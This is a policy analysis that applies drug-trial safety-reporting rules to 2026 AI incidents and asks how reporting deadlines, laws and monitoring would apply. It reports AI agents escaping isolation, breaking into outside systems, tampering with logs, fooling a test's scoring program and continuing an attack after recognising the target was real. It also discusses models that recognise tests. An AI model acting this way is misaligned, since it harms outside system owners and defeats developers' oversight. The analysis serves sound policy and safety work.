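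Under the drug rules, blaming the test set-up rather than the model would not remove a developer's duty to report, though the distinction matters for preventing the next incident. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. OpenAI, by contrast, said its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". If a hospital gives a trial patient ten times the intended dose and his liver fails, the drug has still harmed him. European law expressly extends the reporting duty to medication errors.

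### What would replace a stay in hospital?

No one is known to have died or needed hospital care in any of these incidents, so none would be serious under the medical definition. A rule for AI needs a definition of "serious" that covers harm to computer systems.

Hospital admission works well as a criterion for seriousness in the drug rules, partly because it is easy to verify and shows that someone had to intervene. For AI, an event could count as serious if a model's actions forced the owner of an outside system to shut that system down, replace its credentials or repair it. The drug definition similarly includes events that need treatment to prevent a worse outcome.

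Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials, so that break-in would qualify. Anthropic's first two incidents would too, because the models obtained credentials that the owners could no longer safely use. The third would qualify if the company had to repair its application, which seems likely.

The Medicare incident is harder to classify because it was probably not serious if judged by the damage the agent did, but was serious if judged by whether the owner had to intervene. Services Australia recorded its impact as "low", and a briefing for the minister said there was no evidence that anyone's personal information had been accessed. But the agency took the portal offline and formed a technical team to fix the code. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare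 Portal, Says Report*.

The drug rules let either the sponsor or the investigator classify an event as serious. An AI rule could similarly let either the developer or the owner of the affected system do so. But Services Australia did not know about the incident before 10 September, so until then only OpenAI could have classified it as serious.

None of the incidents seems to have put anyone's life at immediate risk, so the 15-day reporting limit is the closest match. The 7-day limit would apply only under a stricter translation of the drug rules to AI.

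### Was it unexpected?

The AI equivalent of the investigator's brochure would be whatever the developer had written about its models' known behaviour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes cyber offence and loss of control among its risk tiers. Those headings are too broad for a break-in at another company to count as "expected". Similarly, European regulators do not accept "infections" as an entry when the reaction is pneumonia.

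Specialists had reason to foresee something like this. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the drug rules do not excuse a sponsor from reporting a side effect because related drugs have caused it, so escapes by other companies' models would not have excused OpenAI or Anthropic from reporting their own.

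Earlier behaviour by a developer's own models could matter more. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI had then added "unauthorised internet access" to a list of known behaviours, it might not have had to report further cases of the same kind. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents would still have been unexpected, because breaking into someone else's system is more severe than reaching the internet.

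OpenAI and Anthropic could also have argued that the break-ins should be exempt from reporting, like a drug trial's endpoints, because hacking is what a hacking test measures. But these tests measured attacks on simulated or designated targets. An attack on a real company is more like a fatal allergic reaction, which a sponsor must report even in a trial that measures deaths as an endpoint. The endpoint argument would not have helped OpenAI with the Medicare incident, because that agent's task was ordinary research.

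### When did the clock start?

The table applies the drug deadlines to the date each developer learned of the incident. It shows the 15-day limit twice because the EU counts from awareness, while the US rule, as worded, counts from the sponsor's determination.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic's break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer became aware | 20 July | 12 August at the latest | 23 July |
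| 7 days from awareness | 27 July | 19 August | 30 July |
| 15 days from awareness | 4 August | 27 August | 7 August |
| Developer determined that it qualified | 20 July | Unknown; assume 10 September at the latest | 24 July |
| 15 days from determination | 4 August | 25 September at the latest | 8 August |
| Developer first told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Developer went public | 21 July | After the government did | 30 July |

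These notices went to victims or the public, but a drug sponsor must report to a regulator. The comparison therefore shows only whether the developer was ready to tell someone in time.

#### Medicare: 29 days or more

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August. Its security team had recorded the incident by the 12th, so OpenAI waited between 29 and 40 days before emailing Services Australia. Even 29 days would have exceeded both limits, counted from when OpenAI became aware of the incident.

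Under the literal US wording, OpenAI might still have been on time. If it had decided on or after 26 August that the incident was reportable, an email on 10 September would have met the 15-day limit. It would then have had to explain what it had been investigating for at least two weeks. The FDA's 2010 explanation closes most of this loophole for drugs, but an AI law that copied only the regulation's wording would reopen it.

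#### Hugging Face: three earlier warnings

The dates in the table favour OpenAI because they start after the attack, and its staff had noticed its agents misbehaving before then. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several of these signs. The next table shows when reports on them would have been due under the 15-day drug limit and the 72-hour limit in the proposed FRONTIER Act, assuming the signs qualified for reporting.

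| What OpenAI's staff noticed | When | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and gaining unauthorised internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| A takeover of an internal software service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

OpenAI knew of no harm to outsiders from these events, so the drug rules would not have classified them as serious reactions. The events are more like worrying results from animal studies, because an agent that takes administrator control of its developer's own systems suggests a risk to other people's systems.

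But the US reporting period for such findings starts only when the sponsor determines that they suggest a significant risk, and OpenAI does not appear to have done so. In June its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In July the company took the compromised service offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed its hacking tests two days after the alert. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board. OpenAI now acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

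#### Anthropic: records that nobody had read

Anthropic published its account within the 7-day limit, even counting from the start of its review. But it was slow to detect the first incident, which had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened.

Anthropic's tests had no equivalent of the doctor in a drug trial who sees the patient and alerts the sponsor, and the evidence was in transcripts. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

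If a transcript counts as safety information received on the day of the test, Anthropic's report on the April incident was due by 15 May at the latest. That standard is demanding for a company with well over 100,000 transcripts, although software could search them for signs of internet access. If the reporting period starts only when somebody reads the transcript, a developer that monitors its tests poorly will have fewer deadlines to meet.

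### Would the AI laws have covered these incidents?

California's SB 53 was in force during all three incidents, but the FRONTIER Act was not, since its sponsors introduced it on 23 July. The analysis below is an interpretation of the two texts, not a ruling by a court or regulator, and it assumes the models were large enough to be covered.

The Hugging Face attack is the incident most likely to count under SB 53, though it might not. Nobody is known to have been injured and no catastrophe occurred, so the remaining trigger is the one for a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. According to Greenblatt, the agents tried to trick the program that scored the test and to tamper with logs. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for deception that a test deliberately elicits might not apply. OpenAI could reply that fooling a scoring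 program is not the same as subverting its controls, or that the behaviour did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

Nothing suggests that the Medicare agent or Anthropic's models deceived their developers in this way. These incidents would therefore probably fall outside SB 53, unless the law's loss-of-control trigger includes property loss, as Gluck says, and the owners' costs count as such a loss.

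The Hugging Face attack seems to qualify as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, since OpenAI's agents defeated the measures meant to isolate them. The Medicare case is less certain because the bill does not define "loss of control". But OpenAI may have taken as long as eight weeks to discover what its agent had done, so it would be hard to argue that the company had remained in control.

Anthropic would have a better argument, because its models were carrying out tasks it had assigned, through a connection that humans had left open by mistake. The Opus 4.7 incident is the hardest to defend, because the model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

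| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Latest date under the 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, as deception | Probably, as loss of control | 23 July |
| Medicare | Probably not | Arguable | 15 August |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Probably not | Arguable, with Opus 4.7 the clearest case | 27 July |

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines in the EU code of practice run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident. If the code covered these tests, which is doubtful, its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have fallen on 25 July for the Hugging Face incident and 17 August for the Medicare incident.

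Neither developer is publicly known to have reported these incidents to an AI regulator, but reports under SB 53 are confidential, so one could exist. OpenAI's account of its initial response to the Hugging Face attack describes contacts with affected companies and outside experts, but no report to an authority. The victim told law enforcement about the attack. OpenAI did write to Services Australia, a public authority, but only because the agency owned the portal. The agency itself then informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, on 15 September. Anthropic's post mentions the victims, Irregular, the software registry and METR, but no government body.

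### What would a faster duty have changed, and for whom?

A reporting period that started on 20 July could not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack had ended a week earlier. Only a duty to report the earlier warnings might have helped. Under a 72-hour limit, OpenAI's report on the takeover of its internal service would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. An official who read it at once could have asked whether the company had closed every route to the internet before it resumed testing. Under a 15-day limit, the same report would not have been due until 20 July.

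A report on the events of May would have left more time, even under the 15-day limit. Other developers and the organisations their models had broken into might have benefited most. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public announcement and found all three incidents by the next day. If an authority had circulated a warning on 10 June, Anthropic could have started about six weeks earlier. A confidential report that the government did not share would not have had this effect.

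Anthropic's victims would have found out at most three days sooner if they had been notified faster after the discovery on 24 July. They could have found out months sooner if there had been a duty to monitor the tests.

Services Australia had more to gain from earlier reporting. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent got in, and OpenAI had known about the incident for at least the last 34 of them. A report within 15 days of 12 August would have reached the agency two weeks sooner, and one within 7 days about three weeks sooner. The agency had no chance to close the flaw in the meantime, though there is no sign that anyone else exploited it.

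At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He said it had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". European drug law already accepts incomplete first reports of deaths and life-threatening reactions.

OpenAI has set its own deadlines for public disclosure. According to an email among the tabled documents, which cites news reports, it allows six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 business days for those that need a minor investigation. If the count had started on 12 August, the Medicare incident would have become public by 20 or 28 August. But an analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* notes that the process "remains internal and voluntary",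 so OpenAI can change the deadlines or decide that a case needs more time.

For faster reporting to help, the recipient must also be ready to act on it. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and Services Australia then took four days to confirm the flaw and shut the portal. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up that year to deal with such risks, heard nothing until the ninth day.

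## Which features of a drug trial does AI testing lack?

Drug safety reporting depends on several features of a trial that AI testing lacks or has only in part. A law could supply some of them, such as a start date and a list of expected behaviour. A product that stays the same and a comparison group are the hardest to replace, and sponsors need both to find a pattern across many cases. AI developers have an advantage in investigating single cases, because they can often read a record of what the model did and run it again.

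### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. Under approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They identify the conditions that make this workable for drugs and find that AI may not yet meet them. Since their subject is approval, some of their objections matter less for reporting.

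| What drug regulators can rely on | Why AI fits badly | Carpenter and Ezell's reply | Does it weaken reporting before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definable product | Retraining or added software can change a model's risk, so it is unclear what counts as new | New methods may make models harder to alter, though nobody knows how far they will help | Yes, because cases are hard to combine |
| Known companies | Cheaper development could bring in many small developers, and the company that deploys a model may not have built it | Rising training costs may keep the number of developers small | Less, because before release the developer usually runs the model itself |
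| Known harms with measurable risks | Some harms have no known probability, and nobody has yet imagined others | Several kinds of testing can complement one another, and methods are improving | Less, because a company can report an event that nobody predicted |
| Visible development and testing | Developers have reasons to keep their models and tests private | Large training runs use so much computing power that data centres could reveal them | Yes, because a regulator can't ask about a model it has not heard of |
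| Harm that rarely spreads | Others can steal or imitate a model, and developers abroad may face weaker rules | Countries can coordinate, and Europe's drug rules moved towards the stricter US ones | Partly, because a report to one government may not reach the people at risk |

Carpenter and Ezell warn readers not to take their objections as "an impossibility result", because regulators can learn. US drug law began in 1906 with inspection and the power to remove products already on sale. It required approval only decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. They expect regulators to apply lessons from lighter rules, including registration and reporting, to stricter ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval for frontier AI, also recommends that governments take other steps first.

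Carpenter and Ezell give the example of banks, which ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests of AI models are also biased towards dangers that people have already thought of. This supports the case for reporting, because an incident report can describe a danger that nobody had thought of. But, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst harm might happen before regulators have learned enough from incidents.

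### A known first day

By the first day of a drug trial, the sponsor has written a brochure and told the FDA which drug it is testing, so the agency knows whose reports to expect. An AI developer may have no comparable starting date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a model can go from an experiment to something that staff rely on without a clear moment of deployment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

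SB 53's duty to report incidents does not depend on that definition, because it covers developers as soon as they start a large enough training run. The lack of a clear first day matters more for the documents that should exist before anyone uses the model.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a substitute in a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Developers would send the regulator a risk report when they start using a system internally that is riskier than anything they have released. The system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. This is a sensible trigger, but the developer decides whether its system meets it.

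A date is easier to check, and developers can supply one. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview internally, and an early version was available to staff on 24 February 2026. A law could require a notice before staff first use a model for ordinary work, or before the model first gets tools that reach other computers, whichever comes sooner. A rule based only on staff use could start too late, because models can practise with such tools during training.

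The notice should also name the model, as an IND names the drug. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register and to renew every two years, but Kwon and Casper point out that registration identifies the companies, not the systems they run internally.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models, because the Act does not name the day on which coverage begins. Its exclusion for research and prototyping suggests that it does not cover them. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly, because a recital treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On their reading, the Act would cover most models that staff use for real work.

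### A product that stays the same

When a fourth patient in a drug programme has a liver injury, the sponsor can compare the case with the earlier three because all four patients took the same molecule. AI developers, by contrast, keep changing their models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes weight updates as almost weekly and suggests regulating firms instead of individual models. A company can also have several internal versions of one model, with different training and tools.

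Each change may seem too small to report. Suppose a developer updates a model every week, each update makes it 3% better at breaking into computers, and the developer reports only changes of 10% or more. After 12 weeks the model is 43% better and the developer has reported nothing. If the developer had to compare each version with the last one it reported, it would have to file a report in the fourth week.

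Maheshwari and colleagues address this with a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If a change or a serious incident undermines the argument, the developer has 14 days to update the regulator. Quarterly reports cover small changes that add up. Drug regulators get earlier notice, because a US sponsor ordinarily submits a change such as a higher dose before making it, but requiring advance notice of every weekly model update would be hard.

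In the EU, drug trial sponsors must report reactions to the same active substance regardless of its form or strength. An AI rule could similarly group all versions built on one base model and require each report to state the exact version, its tools and its safeguards. An official could then see that two incidents may have the same cause.

The grouping would be much less useful for calculating how often something happens. A tablet and an injection of one substance have the same chemistry, but giving a model a web browser lets it do things it otherwise could not. Carpenter and Ezell likewise argue that pooling data works only if both the products and people's experiences of them are similar enough to compare. Researchers can still study products that change. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports the results of a workshop, contrasts stable drugs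 with changing AI systems but notes that researchers can measure a product's effects without fully understanding how it works.

### People who agreed to the risk

In a drug trial, the sponsor has a list of the participants, who are the people most likely to be hurt. A doctor examines them, and they can decide whether to stay in the trial after a worrying report. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not enrolled in any AI test, and neither organization had an investigator looking out for it.

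A drug trial can also endanger people outside it, because biological products can carry a risk of infection. But Carpenter and Ezell note that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs. An AI developer may not know whose systems its model could reach.

An AI rule would need to require reports to the owner of the affected system, a recipient that the drug rules do not have. The guide to internal-use reports does not include the owner either, because those reports go to regulators, with a summary for the public. The owner may be the only person able to change a stolen password, so the developer should tell them at once and not wait for the regulator's deadline.

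Telling people afterwards does not replace their consent, and a developer can't ask everyone on the internet for permission. Drug law has a partial precedent in the United States, where emergency research on patients who can't consent must have an independent data monitoring committee. By the same logic, a developer whose tests could affect outsiders would need someone independent to monitor the tests. The lack of consent is a reason for stricter reporting on AI than on drugs, because the people at risk have no other source of information.

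### A comparison group and a background rate

In the imaginary blood-pressure trial described earlier, there were nine heart attacks in the treated group and three in the control group. The sponsor could compare these numbers because it knew how many people were in each group. AI incident data often lack that information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still at an early stage, with large studies drawing on public incident databases. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), accurate monitoring depends on better reporting of exposure, meaning how much people use the systems.

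Suppose that in one month, one model tries to get around an access restriction 12 times in 40,000 tasks and another does so 30 times in 300,000. The first model made fewer attempts, but its rate is three times as high, at 3 per 10,000 tasks compared with 1. Developers have these task totals, or could collect them, so a law could require them in each quarterly report.

Investigators can often establish the cause of a model's misbehavior from logs, without a control group, as in the 2026 incidents. Comparing a new model with an older one instead shows whether the new one misbehaves more often.

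A developer can run that comparison unusually well because it can give both models the same tasks and tools, whereas a drug sponsor has to compare different patients or treat the same patient at different times. The developer could also use the older model's past record. Drug sponsors may also use a historical control, according to Pharma Now, a trade site.

Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to compare internal models with publicly available ones, to show how much risk internal use adds. But the baseline rises with every release, so if each new model is only slightly riskier than the last public one, every comparison will look reassuring while the total risk keeps growing. Placebo-controlled drug trials don't have this problem, because a placebo does not get stronger from one trial to the next. Developers should also compare each model with an older one, and keep that same baseline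 for several years.

Results from copies of a model also may not be statistically independent. Two patients' heart attacks are usually separate events, but agents can share instructions, mistakes and even messages, as the 700 that joined the Hugging Face attack did. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests in 10 batches of 100, and runs in the same batch tend to have similar results. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* measures how alike the runs in a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, and the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

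Rare disasters are even harder to test for. If a model breaks out in none of 30,000 independent runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. At a million tasks a month, there could still be nearly 100 breakouts a month. Drug regulation works with large samples and well-defined risks, and Carpenter and Ezell consider the mismatch with AI's risks one of the two greatest obstacles to FDA-style approval for AI. The other is the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development.

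Aggregate analysis would therefore suit frequent, minor misbehaviour. An AI developer could list attempts to open blocked files in advance as expected events, count them, and report only a clear increase, as the FDA tells drug sponsors to do with anticipated events. The developer would need to report each serious event individually, such as a model entering an outsider's computer system.

### A list of expected behaviour

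Under the drug rules, a sponsor can tell whether an event is unexpected only by checking it against a document. AI developers write several documents that might be used for the same check.

| Document | When it is ready | Weakness as a list of expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, a company's policy for managing severe risks | Often before the model exists | Covers categories of risk, not the behaviour of one model |
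| System card, an account of a model's abilities and test results | Usually at release | Too late for most internal use, and may describe a different version |
| Internal-use risk report, as Maheshwari and colleagues propose it | When a riskier model comes into internal use, then updated | Includes early warning signs that nobody should treat as acceptable |

The internal-use report is the best starting point for a list of expected behaviours, because it would exist during the period that matters and describe the model's actual tools. Maheshwari and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for the report, asking developers to include any concerning behaviour they have observed, even if it did little harm. They also ask developers to explain why serious misbehaviour in other companies' models will not happen in their own. This information is useful as a warning, but it would be dangerous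 to treat every behaviour in the report as expected and therefore exempt from further reporting. Developers would then report less the more problems they had already seen.

A developer could go further and write on the first day that its model may deceive staff, avoid monitoring and enter other people's systems. If a rule accepted those entries, almost nothing the model did later would count as unexpected. Commenters raised the same objection to the FDA's 2010 rule.

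An AI rule could avoid this by copying the EU's short, separate list of expected reactions. The conditions for that list translate fairly directly:

- The developer must have seen the behaviour more than once.
- The entry must be specific. "Reads files outside its assigned folder" would qualify, but "unauthorised access" would not.
- The entry must give a rate, such as 4 times per 10,000 tasks, and the developer must report a clear increase.
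- Access to an outsider's system without permission could never go on the list, just as deaths cannot for an unapproved drug.

An authority would also have to agree to each new entry, as in the EU. With these conditions the list is a good enough substitute, though a new model's list would be short, so the developer would have much to report at first.

A drug's side effect may be inseparable from its benefit, so regulators accept that it will recur, but a developer can often retrain an AI model or remove the tool it misused. An AI rule could therefore make each entry expire after a few months unless the developer explains why it has not fixed the behaviour.

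### Dose

Sponsors raise the dose in steps so that the first sign of harm appears while exposure is still low. If something goes wrong, they or the FDA can cap the dose without ending the trial. A doctor also learns little from a safety report without knowing how much of the drug the patient took.

The nearest AI counterpart is what a model has permission to do. A developer can start a model in an isolated environment, then let it read files, then edit them, and only later connect it to the internet. Maheshwari and colleagues ask for much of the information that such steps would require, including whether a model can execute commands, with what privileges, and how much of its code goes into live systems without human review. They also ask roughly how many people have each kind of access, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. Kwon and Casper report that, under the EU's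 code of practice, giving a model more tools or more computing power while it runs may be a reason to update its documentation.

The number of copies of a model is more like the number of patients in a trial than the dose. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of breaking into an outside system. If the copies act independently, the chance of at least one break-in that day is about 0.1% with 10 copies, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. The risk per copy is the same in all three cases. The overall risk may be higher if copies can exchange messages, because one can share what it finds with the others.

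Permissions also differ from a dose. Doubling a dose often makes its effect somewhat stronger, but adding a single network connection can enable a previously harmless model to attack a stranger. Unlike a drug, which can't raise its own dose, a model may find a way to increase its own permissions, which is why Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to report whether it can.

Limits on a model's access are a reasonable counterpart to dose limits for controlling a test and describing an incident, but they are a poor guide to how much more harm the next increase in access would cause. Every report should state the permissions the model was supposed to have and those it actually had, since the difference may have caused the incident.

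### A product that can recognise a test

Some AI models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI testers would therefore have to blind the model itself, whereas researchers in a drug trial blind the patients.

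Keeping a model from recognising that it is being tested is becoming difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. When one record of each kind was compared, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. The study asked the models to identify tests, so it does not show that they would notice one unprompted or act on it.

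Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

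A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it is being observed. Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave worse if it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. One of Anthropic's models reached that conclusion during a real break-in. A developer therefore shouldn't use a clean test result to dismiss an incident from ordinary work, or dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

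Although no proposed substitute removes this problem, it undermines approval more than reporting. An approval decision depends largely on how a model behaves in tests, but much of what a developer would report comes from internal use. There the model is doing real work, and any damage is real even if the model treated the situation as a test. Developers who report a test result should say whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, so readers can judge how much weight to give the result.

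### Where AI is easier to observe than a patient

A doctor investigating a death in a trial has blood tests, notes and perhaps a post-mortem, but can't repeat the events with a lower dose to see whether the patient would have survived. An AI developer can have a timestamped record of every command the model issued, every file it opened and every message it sent. The developer can also restore the same version of the model and run the task again, then change one thing, such as the instructions or the network connection, to find out what made the difference.

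Maheshwari and colleagues ask developers to report whether they log all interactions with internal models. They also want a technical annex with each evaluation's prompts, surrounding software and scoring rules, so others can reproduce the evaluation. A regulator could use similar details to check a developer's explanation of an incident.

Developers can estimate how many incidents they miss by planting known bad behaviour in a model's work and counting how often the monitoring system flags it. Suppose it catches 80% of the planted cases, and in 100,000 ordinary tasks it raises 1,040 alarms, of which staff confirm 40 as real. The true number of incidents is then probably about 50, so the monitoring missed about 10. This estimate is too low if real incidents are harder to spot than planted ones, and staff still have to examine 1,000 false alarms to find the 40 real cases. Drug regulators have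 no such method, because nobody can plant liver injuries in a trial to see whether doctors report them.

These advantages depend on developers keeping and reading the records, and Anthropic did not read its test transcripts promptly in 2026. Logs also show a model's actions more clearly than its reasons. Many models write out their reasoning, but Maheshwari and colleagues point to doubts about whether this text reflects how a model reached its decision. They cite at least two occasions when Anthropic accidentally trained models on that text, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

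Repeating a run has limits too. A model's output varies by chance, so if it misbehaves in 1 of 100 attempts, a developer needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour again. The developer can't repeat an attack on a real company, so it must simulate the target, and the model might recognise the simulation. If staff have deleted that version of the model, the developer can't repeat the run at all. A record-keeping rule like the one for US drug sponsors would therefore have to cover the model itself, its tools, its instructions and the logs.

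## Would reporting work without an approval decision at the end?

Reporting on AI models could work without an approval decision if developers had other reasons to be candid and the authority receiving the reports could act on them. The main argument against it has three steps:

1. Drug sponsors report harm candidly because the FDA can halt their trial and later decides whether they may sell the drug.
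2. Most authorities that receive AI incident reports, or would under the proposed laws, can do neither.
3. AI developers will therefore report late, leave out details, or read the law so narrowly that they have nothing to report.

### What the approval decision adds

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), which Carpenter marks as preliminary, supports the first step. He points out that drug companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones, partly because of patents. Even a profitable company therefore depends on future approvals and has good reason to behave well towards the FDA.

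An approval requirement also produces information, because a company runs more experiments than it otherwise would if the regulator's standard is higher than its own. A reporting duty alone covers only what a developer happens to find, so a developer that tests less has less to report.

Companies seem to become less punctual once they have approval. The FDA often asks them for further studies of drugs already on sale. Carpenter cites research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do such studies five years later. In a later study of drugs approved from 2013 to 2016, more than seven in ten commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020. These figures are only indirect evidence about safety reporting, because a clinical study takes years and costs far more than a report on something that has already happened.

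The FDA's power has not always made sponsors candid. The researchers in Jesse Gelsinger's trial did not promptly report severe liver toxicity, although the agency could have halted the trial. In 1985, Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to failing to tell the FDA about four deaths and six illnesses linked to Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the agency had approved in 1982. The court fined the company $25,000.

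Approval also gives a company more to lose by being honest, because reporting a death may keep its drug from being approved. Suppose hiding an incident spares a company a delay that would cost $200 million. The company gains by hiding it unless the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds $200 million.

| Penalty if caught | Chance of being caught that would deter the company |
|---|---|
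| $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53 | Even certainty would not be enough |
| $1 million a day for 300 days, as the FRONTIER Act would allow | More than 67% |
| Loss of a product worth $4 billion | More than 5% |

The table assumes that an honest report would cause the delay, so it seems to confirm that reporting needs approval behind it. If the authority can't delay the model, the company may gain little by hiding the incident, and a modest fine may be enough to deter it. US aviation deliberately uses this effect by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An authority without strong powers may therefore still receive candid reports, though it will need someone else to act on them.

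### Power without a procedure

The second step is correct about the state laws, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets the recipient of a report suspend a model. The proposed FRONTIER Act, however, would give the commerce secretary that power in an emergency.

In practice, the federal government has already stopped a model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, writes that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but received very different treatment.

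The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but argues that an informal process can be worse because a formal regulator has to work from published standards, give reasons and allow appeals. Cato says that in the Fable case the government relied on verbal evidence and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

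This kind of power is likely to discourage candid reporting. A sponsor that reports a death to the FDA knows the grounds on which the agency can impose a clinical hold, and it can expect written reasons and a way to resume the trial. An AI developer that reports a dangerous ability can't predict whether officials will do nothing or cut off its customers, so its lawyers have reason to advise it to say as little as possible. A law with clear grounds for suspension, a time limit and a right of appeal could improve reporting even if it gave the government no new power in practice.

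### Penalties, insiders and publicity

Cars are a well-documented example of reporting without product approval. US manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, but since 2021 the federal highway safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's report to the agency left out the dragging. The company later recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty and to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

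The reporting duty made Cruise's omission punishable, though it did not make the company candid. The fines were small for a company of its size. Three weeks after the crash, California did more damage to Cruise's business by suspending its permits to run driverless cars. Those permits are a form of approval, and the threat of losing them had not led Cruise to file a complete report either.

Banks are another precedent. Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a bank may release a product, yet regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The precedent is only partial because banks need permission to operate, which gives their regulators a lot of power over them. Carpenter also points out that regulated companies set up compliance departments,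 whose records and routine contact with officials make the companies easier to observe. A reporting law could have that effect on AI companies without an approval decision.

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had recommended whistleblower protection a few months before the state passed the law. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's power, points out that the FDA also relies on doctors and insurers to catch what it misses. AI has few equivalents to them. A doctor has a professional duty to patients, independent of the sponsor, while an engineer who finds a worrying transcript usually works for the company that would have to report it.

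Investigators with legal powers can also obtain a company's records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies and will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A developer that knows its internal messages may come out later has a reason to report accurately now. But it also has a reason to write less down, and its reports can take longer if it fears lawsuits and has lawyers edit them.

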